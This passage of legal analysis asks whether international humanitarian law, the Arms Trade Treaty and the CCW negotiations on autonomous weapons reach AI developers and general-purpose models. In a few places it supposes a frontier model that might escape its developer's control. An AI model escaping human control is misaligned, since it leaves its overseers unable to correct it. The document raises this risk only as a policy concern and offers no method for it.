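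Votes at the UN, which Shahabuddeen would have preferred, help even less. Fewer than half of the states in the committee supported even the modest draft resolution on civilian AI. Weeramantry could count on almost everyone giving the same answer to his question about leukaemia, but even the experts disagree about whether a company may train a more capable model that has some unknown chance of escaping control. A catastrophe could settle public opinion quickly, so this weakness may not be permanent.

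The premise that conscience is law in itself faces more settled opposition. Britain, the United States and Australia have all adopted the narrow reading, and the Kupreškić judges found that practice was against the broad one. Governments have not been entirely consistent, and they seem to find it easier to invoke the public conscience against other countries' weapons than to review their own against it. Ticehurst records that in the nuclear case Australia told the Court that weapons with such disastrous effects were "no longer compatible with the dictates of public conscience".

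A supporter of the broad reading could answer that the Martens Clause would be pointless if states could escape it by objecting. Weeramantry similarly pointed out that the nuclear powers had accepted the general principles of humanitarian law long before nuclear weapons existed. His argument works well for a principle such as distinction, because states knew what they were accepting, but it is much weaker for a standard whose content depends on what the public later comes to think.

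Even if governments changed their minds and the polls were overwhelming, the argument would still fail at its second premise. The clause protects "civilians and combatants", and Martens's version protected "populations and belligerents". Both phrases describe people in relation to a war. Article 1(2) is also part of a treaty on armed conflict, so a case "not covered" most naturally means a situation in a war for which the drafters supplied no rule. The Protocol does not cover fishing quotas either, but that does not bring them under the Martens Clause. Training a civilian model in peacetime is outside the law's subject in the same way.

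Even judges who read the clause broadly have limited it to conduct connected with warfare. In the Krupp trial of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg described it as a yardstick for cases that occur "in warfare, or concomitant to warfare". Shahabuddeen wrote repeatedly that it governs "military conduct".

He also cited the Corfu Channel case, which is his supporters' best reply. In 1946, in peacetime, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania had a duty to warn them, based partly on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". Considerations of humanity can therefore create legal duties in peacetime. But the Court did not derive the duty from the Martens Clause, and it did not rely on the Hague Convention on naval mines because that treaty applied only in wartime.

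The Court also relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. For someone worried about a dangerous laboratory, this rule is more promising than the Martens Clause because it applies in peacetime and concerns what a government permits at home. The government would have to know of the danger, as the Court found that Albania knew of the minefield. However, the obligation belongs to general international law, so relying on it does not show that humanitarian law covers AI development.

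The nuclear case also does not support extending the clause from use to development, since the General Assembly asked only about threat and use. In 1986 the Court had said that no rule limits the level of a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. Shahabuddeen distinguished that statement because it concerned the possession of arms, and he applied the clause only to the use of nuclear weapons. The clause can hardly forbid a company to train a language model if it does not forbid a government to build a hydrogen bomb.

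### If the broad reading prevailed

If a court nevertheless adopted Shahabuddeen's reading in full, the ruling would mainly affect armed forces. A state at war could no longer defend its use of an AI system by pointing out that no treaty or custom forbade it. If the court found that the public conscience rejects letting software choose whom to kill, no state could lawfully use autonomous weapons against people, even if it had refused to join Additional Protocol I or any new treaty. The court might reach the same conclusion about releasing a self-spreading hacking agent into networks that an enemy's army shares with hospitals. Reviewers would have to apply these standards to new weapons, and a ministry might have to rebuild its targeting tool so that an officer made each decision.

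This would affect the laboratory only through its military customers, who might cancel contracts or demand a model that hands decisions back to a person more often. The clause would not limit how capable the laboratory's civilian models could be.

Campaigners could also try to repeat the World Court Project with a question about AI. They would need a majority in the General Assembly, where 78 votes were enough in 1994. The resulting opinion would not bind states, and a question modeled on the nuclear one would concern the use of AI in war. The International Court of Justice did look beyond use in its 1996 opinion, holding unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. But it based that duty chiefly on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states had promised to negotiate, and they have made no comparable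 promise about AI.

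## Does the duty to "ensure respect" oblige states to supervise AI developers?

Under Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, states "undertake to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". Every state has joined the Conventions, so this duty applies to the United States, which is not bound by Additional Protocol I. A state may be able to meet the duty only by regulating its AI laboratories. If so, IHL would constrain AI companies indirectly, even though it places no duties on them.

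*Common Article 1 and the Duty to "Ensure Respect"* (Schmitt and Watts, 2020) traces the phrase "in all circumstances" to the Geneva Conventions of 1929. There it meant that a state had to obey the rules even if its enemy broke them, and regardless of who was to blame for the war. This meaning is narrower than the wording suggests, since "all circumstances" could include a training run in peacetime. In 1949 states added the words "ensure respect" to extend the duty to their populations.

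The article still imposes some duties in peacetime. Schmitt and Watts quote the ICRC's 1952 commentary, which says that a state must prepare the legal and material means of enforcing the Conventions before a war starts. Those means could reasonably include a power to stop companies, including any that sell AI, from supplying an army that commits atrocities. Supervising the training of every new model would go much further.

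Another difficulty is that the undertaking in the Geneva Conventions is to ensure respect for "the present Convention". The Conventions mostly protect people in enemy hands, along with hospitals and medical staff. The main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, which repeats the undertaking for its own parties. The United States is not one of them, so for it the treaty text covers a strike on a hospital more clearly than a careless strike on a market. Lawyers who favour a broad duty avoid this gap by treating the duty as customary law that covers all of IHL.

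### Helping a violator and failing to stop one

The ICRC reads the duty to ensure respect as covering other countries' armies as well as a state's own. States may not encourage, aid or assist violations by foreign armies, and must do "everything reasonably in their power" to prevent and stop them. For example, a state that sells shells to an army bombarding a hospital violates the ban on assistance, while a state that merely fails to use its influence over that army violates only the duty to prevent.

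The ban on assistance is less controversial because general international law has a similar rule. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state may not knowingly help another state commit an act that would be unlawful for both of them. Zigane adds in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. She thinks American aid to Israel meets this test, partly because the American government had notice, through UN reports, of violations involving AI. Her argument about intention is the easiest to dispute, since a government can support an ally's war without wanting the ally to break the law.

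The ICRC's 2016 commentary avoids that dispute by saying that states must not knowingly contribute to violations, whatever their intentions. A 2021 post on the ICRC's blog treats this as a departure from the general rules on state responsibility.

Lawyers disagree much more about the duty to prevent. The 1952 commentary gave Common Article 1 four paragraphs and said that other states "may, and should" try to bring a violator back into compliance. The 2016 commentary gave it 74 and treated prevention as a legal duty. Schmitt and Watts reject this reading. They rely on Frits Kalshoven, who studied the drafting in detail and concluded that states have a legal duty to impose the rules on their own forces and populations, but only a moral one to influence other states. They also point out that most governments say nothing about most violations, so if silence were unlawful, nearly every state would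 be breaching the Conventions nearly all the time.

In *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions*, Hill-Cawthorne (2023) answers that governments have political reasons not to accuse one another of silence. He gives more weight to what they have said. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have cited Common Article 1 when calling for action, as in a December 2022 resolution that asked all parties to keep trying to ensure Israel's respect for the Fourth Convention in occupied Palestinian territory. He counts the United States, Britain, Canada and Israel as dissenters but finds that each has supported the wider reading at other times.

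The law of treaties determines whether a majority is enough. States' later practice counts as authoritative if it establishes "the agreement of the parties", which the International Law Commission takes to mean all of them. Hill-Cawthorne argues that courts have accepted less. In *Loizidou v Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights relied on the practice of nearly all its member states to rule against Turkey, which had consistently disagreed. That precedent supports his argument, but Turkey had accepted the court's power to interpret the treaty, and no court has comparable power over the United States under the Geneva Conventions.

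The wider reading probably has majority support, but the dissenters include the United States and Britain, where several leading AI laboratories are based. The ICRC acknowledged in its 2020 commentary that states disagree about the legal nature of the duty to prevent. The duty is also vague. A post in ILA Reporter, the blog of the International Law Association's Australian branch, raises the questions of what is "reasonably" within a state's power and how much diligence the law requires.

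### What the International Court of Justice has said

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice refused to treat the contras' abuses as American acts. But it held that the United States had to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, and so could not encourage the contras to violate them. In 1983 the CIA had supplied the contras with a manual that discussed "neutralizing" judges and police officers, and explained how to justify shooting a civilian who tried to leave a captured town. The Court held that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law by producing and distributing this manual.

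The judges considered whether the contras had received the CIA manual's advice in circumstances that made unlawful acts "likely or foreseeable", a phrase the ICRC quotes in ILA Reporter. The manual provided information rather than weapons, so a state could probably violate the same duty by supplying software that recommends unlawful targets. But unlike general-purpose AI, the manual was written for a particular force in a particular war.

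The Court went further in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank. It said every party to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure compliance with it, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict". Judge Pieter Kooijmans voted against the paragraph on other states' obligations, objecting that the Court had not explained why Common Article 1 bound states outside the conflict. The opinion is the best judicial support for the wider reading, but it isn't binding, and the Court said little about what each state must do.

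In 2024 Nicaragua asked the Court to order Germany to stop its military aid to Israel. The Court refused by fifteen votes to one, noting that the value of German export licences had fallen from about 200 million euros in October 2023 to about one million in March 2024. But it repeated the 2004 reading and reminded all states of their obligations when transferring arms to parties to a conflict, to avoid the risk that recipients would use the arms to violate the Conventions.

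The order was preliminary and did not decide whether Germany had broken the law. It still matters for AI companies because the case concerned licences for private firms' sales as well as direct government aid. A government that licenses such sales can hardly say that Common Article 1 is irrelevant because a company owns the goods. But the order did not consider what companies may develop.

### Buchan's claim about private developers

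Buchan makes the most direct argument for controlling development. He argues that a state must use every means it has to make everyone within its borders or jurisdiction obey IHL. He concludes that it must stop private actors from developing or supplying non-compliant weapons, means or methods of warfare, such as indiscriminate computer software.

Buchan's authorities support his premise better than his conclusion. To support a duty to control everyone on a state's territory, he cites the page where Kalshoven sums up his study. Kalshoven says there that states must impose the rules on their populations, but he refers to "the applicable rules" and does not mention developing weapons. A company that writes an indiscriminate program and leaves it on a server has not attacked anyone, so it is hard to say which rule the government has failed to impose on it.

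For the conclusion itself, Buchan cites the page of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law that sets out Rule 139. That rule requires each party to a conflict to ensure respect by its armed forces and by others who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It does not cover an independent company in a country at peace, because the country is not a party to a conflict and the company does not act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Rule 144 of the same study, states must not encourage violations by parties to a conflict and must use their influence to stop them. This is closer to what Buchan needs, but it also concerns the conduct of those fighting.

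Buchan's argument is stronger for supply than for development. If a government knows that a company is about to deliver an indiscriminate program to an army that will use it, stopping the delivery is an obvious way to prevent a violation. His argument about development is harder to accept because, according to Sari and Evans, even a state may develop a weapon that it could not lawfully use, unless a disarmament treaty forbids it.

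Even if Buchan is right on both points, his claim covers only products that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. A program that attacks every computer it can reach, military or civilian, might be one. A general-purpose model is not, because it has many lawful military and civilian uses.

### A training run, an export licence and a targeting tool

Suppose the laboratory in the running example asks its government for permission to train a larger model. Granting permission would not assist a violation, because nobody has planned one. On the ICRC's reading, the duty to prevent violations begins when there is a foreseeable risk that a party to a conflict will commit them. The government can foresee that some army will eventually misuse some model, but it cannot identify the army, the war or the use. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the International Court of Justice said that the separate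 duty to prevent genocide arises once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A general expectation of misuse probably does not meet that standard.

The answer would change if the government learned that the laboratory was training the model to help an army at war find civilians to attack. Supporters of the wider reading would then expect the government to use its powers to stop the work. Schmitt and Watts would expect this only if the government was itself a party to the war. Even if the government had no duty to act, the laboratory's staff could still be criminally liable.

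Now suppose the laboratory applies for a licence to sell access to its finished model to an army that has repeatedly bombed hospitals. The government knows about the bombings, but as with criminal complicity, much depends on how the army intends to use the model. Using it to draft payroll letters would have little to do with any further bombing. But if the army will use it to analyse drone footage for the unit that bombed the hospitals, further violations are easy to foresee.

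The required state of mind could decide this case. Under the ICRC's 2016 commentary, a state must not transfer weapons if facts or past patterns lead it to expect that the recipient will use them to violate the Conventions. If the same standard applied to model access, the army's record and its plans for the footage should be enough to require the government to refuse. Under Article 16, the government could argue that it did not know of any particular unlawful strike and did not intend to facilitate one. Each hospital the army bombed after getting access would weaken that argument.

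Because the army uses the model online, the government has options it would not have with shells. It could license the payroll work and forbid the model's use for targeting, require the laboratory to report suspicious use, and withdraw the licence if the army broke the conditions. On the wider reading, these options probably increase what the government must do, because the duty depends on what is reasonably in its power. If the laboratory had released the model for anyone to download, the government could do very little about the army's copy.

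In the last case, the government itself gives the same army a finished targeting tool. Government officials have trained the operators and know that the unit uses the tool's recommendations to bomb hospitals. This is close to the CIA manual in Nicaragua, and the government would probably violate the ban on assistance even if it rejected any wider duty to prevent. As with complicity, updates it supplied after learning of the bombings would count as prohibited assistance even if the original delivery did not.

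A faulty tool is a harder case. Suppose a government's own tests show that a tool often mistakes ambulances for military vehicles, and the government supplies it to an ally without disclosing this. Violations are foreseeable if the ally's officers have little time to check each target. Unlike criminal complicity, the duty to ensure respect does not require proof that anyone committed a war crime, so it is better suited to defective AI. The government could do a good deal to meet this duty by disclosing the fault and withholding the tool until engineers fixed it.

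### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, sets more specific rules for arms exports. Under Article 6(3), a state may not authorise a transfer if it has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the recipient would use the items for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians, or certain other war crimes. This requires stronger proof than the ICRC's reading of Common Article 1, which allows a government to infer future violations from past ones. It also does not cover many careless violations, such as a failure to take precautions.

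If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL. The state must consider measures that would reduce the danger, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. Article 7 might therefore require the government to refuse an export to the army that has bombed hospitals, even if the government lacks the knowledge that Article 6 requires.

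Neither article helps much with AI models, because the treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and certain parts, and doesn't list software. A program that guides a missile is covered in practice when the exporter ships it inside the missile. If a company sells targeting software separately, a lawyer could argue that it is a component of the armed drones that depend on it. However, Article 4 covers parts and components only when they are exported in a form that provides the capability to assemble the weapons, which suggests hardware. A 2011 draft by the chairman of the negotiations listed technology as a separate category, but states left it out of the final treaty.

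Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may apply its rules more widely than it requires, and some governments already control military software under other rules. The European Union's common list of military goods includes software specially designed or modified for military use, and member states must apply a clear-risk test like Britain's before they license exports of listed items. The list probably covers the contractor's targeting tool but not the laboratory's general-purpose model. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to join.

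## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons reach the models inside them?

States left technology off the Arms Trade Treaty's list, but they could still cover military software in a new treaty. The closest prospect is the instrument on autonomous weapons that they are discussing under the CCW. The drafts so far would cover a general-purpose model only once it had become a component of a weapon. The duties would fall mainly on states, not on the laboratory that trained the model.

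### Two more years of talks

On 21 November 2026, the CCW's review conference gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the experts are expected to recommend in 2028 whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

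Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to start negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the number at 76, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the November conference. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That figure probably overstates support for a CCW treaty, because the Assembly includes states outside the CCW and an "instrument" need not be binding.

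Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the November conference to open formal negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press reports from Reuters, and any one of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

According to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Britain and China wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept. Austria warned that another mandate only to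 deliberate would not settle anything, and the November compromise goes only a little further than such a mandate.

### A weapon, a component or neither

The experts will start from non-binding "elements" that they adopted by consensus on 5 September 2026. These define a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirm that IHL applies to it, require human control and judgment, and add measures on risk and accountability.

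Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the core of the definition, which covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, without intervention by a human operator. The group's draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes the makeup of such a system more fully, as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components".

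Under the December wording, a general-purpose model on its developer's servers is neither a weapon nor a component of one, because it isn't connected to any weapon. If a contractor installs a copy in an armed drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, the drone and its software together are the autonomous weapon system, and the model is one of its technological components, but a copy that the developer sells to accountants is still outside the definition.

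The definition also excludes the contractor's earlier targeting tool, because an officer approves each target. It excludes the Maven platform too, if American forces use it as they say they do, with people making the final decisions. A treaty with this definition would therefore not cover advising people on targets, the best-known military use of general-purpose models.

The September definition is broader in another respect. Before the experts adopted it, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that it depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose and function. This capability test is almost the opposite of the design test in the blinding-laser protocol.

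The capability test could matter a good deal to a contractor that builds weapons on commercial models. Suppose it sells an armed drone with instructions that an operator must approve every strike, but the drone's software can select and attack targets without the operator. On the chair's reading, the drone counts as autonomous despite the instructions. General-purpose models make this more likely, since they often have capabilities that the contractor did not request. But the capability must belong to the whole armed system, so the model itself does not count as a weapon under the test.

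In den Bosch also explained how the definition treats groups of targets. It apparently excludes a weapon that pursues a particular enemy formation chosen by the people planning the attack. If they specify only that the weapon should attack tanks, and it selects which ones, the definition covers it.

Lundgren and Wood think the definition is far too broad. A system built only to destroy equipment is also "capable of" killing people, for example when debris from its target falls on houses. They point out that similar definitions cover some weapons that armies have had for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar. Some of these weapons need no AI. A treaty that used this definition would regulate a way of attacking and could do so without mentioning AI models.

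A hacking agent is harder to classify because it has no gun or missile attached. An agent that could choose a hospital's network and shut it down, killing patients, seems to have the capability the definition describes. To be covered, it would also have to be a weapon system, and states disagree about whether software alone can be a weapon. All five existing CCW protocols concern physical weapons, so a government that wanted to exclude hacking agents would have a reasonable argument.

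### Duties before deployment

Several duties in the December draft applied before anyone used a weapon. Under the strictest, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully. A state could keep a small number of them for training and for developing countermeasures. Sari and Evans describe a freedom to make and own such weapons, which this duty would have ended.

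Other provisions dealt with how people build and test the weapons. States were to:

- review the legality of new systems, and again after changes that significantly affect how a system selects and attacks targets;
- test systems in realistic simulations of the places where they would operate;
- reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and the tendency of operators to trust software too readily;
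- ensure that a system could not significantly change the parameters of its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- ensure that people could deactivate a system in time, or that it could disable or destroy itself.

The draft worded these as things states "should" do. One sentence used the stronger "must" but did not specify who was bound: the prohibitions and other measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. A critic of the three limits could argue that it bound suppliers, since they do much of the design. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the draft's list of those with obligations under IHL, which leaves out companies.

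Even the duty on data sets would probably begin too late to affect the original training of a general-purpose model. It applied before deployment and throughout the life cycle of an autonomous weapon, and that life cycle is most naturally read as beginning when someone sets out to make the weapon. A ministry buying the contractor's drone would have to ask whether the footage used to adapt the model showed enough civilians, but the laboratory would have no duty to answer questions about the model's original training data.

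Much of this was dropped in the last week of talks. On 3 September, the chair, in den Bosch, removed the paragraph on manufacture, according to another unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons. The chair said the subject might return in later negotiations.

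According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. States still have to conduct legal reviews before using a weapon, and the chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures to reduce risk apply at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. But Article 36 already requires many states to conduct legal reviews, and the cuts mostly affected the parts of the text closest to a laboratory's work.

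### The CCW's own scope

The scope of the CCW would also limit any new protocol to it. Under Article 1, the convention and its protocols apply in the situations described in Common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions, which are mainly occupations and wars between states. The parties agreed an amendment in 2001 to add civil wars. In the December draft, the definition of an autonomous weapon opened with a phrase tying it to the scope of the CCW, in square brackets to mark the wording as disputed. When in den Bosch presented the final version, he called it a definition "within the framework of the CCW".

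By default, a protocol would not cover a police force that used an autonomous weapon in peacetime. It would also be poorly suited to banning manufacture, because a ban that took effect only when war began would come after most of the weapons had been built.

States have found ways around this problem. When Germany and Belgium joined the CCW's revised protocol on mines, they declared that they would observe at all times the provisions that could by their nature apply in peacetime. The 2001 amendment also allows later protocols to set their own scope, so the parties could agree a protocol that restricted the development of autonomous weapons in peacetime.

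The consensus rule is a bigger obstacle, because the states that insisted on weakening the September text would have to accept the wider scope. The experts' new mandate also concerns the application of IHL. Even a protocol that applied in peacetime would still be about weapons. It could restrict the contractor's work on the drone before a war, but it would not reach a laboratory training a model for accountants, because the laboratory would not be developing a weapon.

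### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that restricts the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use. According to Coco's account for the Lieber Institute, the ICRC called in 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on the use of any autonomous weapon against people, and for regulation of the development and use of the rest. It repeated these demands after the November conference.

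In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed additions to the experts' draft. One would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Another would let the remaining autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An autonomous weapon could then not be used against a school that the enemy has turned into a headquarters, although a commander could still order an ordinary strike on it.

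The experts' December draft would have allowed a drone to hunt soldiers on its own if it could do so lawfully. Under the ICRC's proposal, the same drone would be illegal, and because the ban covers design, the contractor's government would have to act before the drone flew. If the contractor adapted a commercial vision model to recognise soldiers as targets, that work would be part of the prohibited design. The laboratory's original model also recognises people, but it was designed to caption photographs and describe scenes to blind users, not to target anyone.

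The ban on unpredictable weapons might affect general-purpose models more. If a reviewer could not predict how a drone running on a language model would choose its targets, the state would have to give up the drone. Laboratories that wanted to sell models for use in weapons would then have a reason to make those models more predictable, which would also benefit their civilian customers.

### A precedent for wider rules on AI?

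Supporters of limits on frontier AI might still value an autonomous weapons treaty because later negotiators could copy parts of it. Several measures in the December draft resemble safeguards people want for powerful civilian systems: someone can switch the system off, it can't rewrite its own task, and experts retest it after a significant change. If the major military powers accepted such rules for their weapons, they would find it harder to call the same rules unworkable for a commercial model.

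Diplomats reuse wording from earlier agreements. To replace one disputed paragraph, in den Bosch took language from the CCW's preamble because every party had already agreed to it. A later agreement on AI could borrow the phrases on human control and testing for the same reason.

Regulators could borrow less from the treaty on suppliers, because the December draft gave suppliers no duties of their own. The testing and update terms in government contracts might become a more useful model for regulators than anything in the treaty.

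The testing rules also lack a standard that would suit civilian AI. A weapon passes if an army can use it while complying with IHL. For a model that might escape its developer's control or help an amateur make a pathogen, states would have to decide what counts as safe enough, and no draft on autonomous weapons helps them do that.

The opposing worry is that a weapons treaty would confirm that only weapons need international rules. Some of the language around the talks supports this worry. In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed a principle that their measures should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of autonomous technology. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in September 2026 that nothing in the experts' report should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities". It added that nobody should read the report as requiring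 states to share source code or training data.

The December draft contained no clause protecting civilian research. The closest was a reference to "commercial restrictions on proprietary information" in a sentence encouraging states to exchange their practices on legal reviews. Türkiye's statement gives only its own understanding of the report and does not bind other governments. But if a lawyer later argued that the rules on bias extended to a laboratory's training data, Türkiye could say that it had rejected that reading from the start.

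A treaty can protect peaceful uses of a technology and still regulate civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to avoid hampering peaceful chemistry, but it also requires them to declare certain civilian factories and open them to international inspectors. States accepted inspections because an ordinary chemical plant could make ingredients for weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise protect civilian AI research and still require governments to supervise some of it.

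The September deletions are therefore a worse sign for supporters of wider limits than the protective language is. States had a draft that mentioned design and development but adopted a text without those references. A government that opposes international rules on AI laboratories could cite this change in later negotiations, though the argument would have limited force because the text is not binding and the chair left the question of manufacture open.

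Campaigners may try to avoid the CCW. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible place to negotiate a treaty, where a majority could start work without the consent of the United States or Russia. Negotiators could ban the development of some autonomous weapons, cover police as well as armies, and set their own rules on when the treaty applies. But the major military powers could refuse to join, as the United States and Russia did with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The American companies that supply models to armed forces would then be bound only by American law, unless they wanted to sell to a country that had joined.
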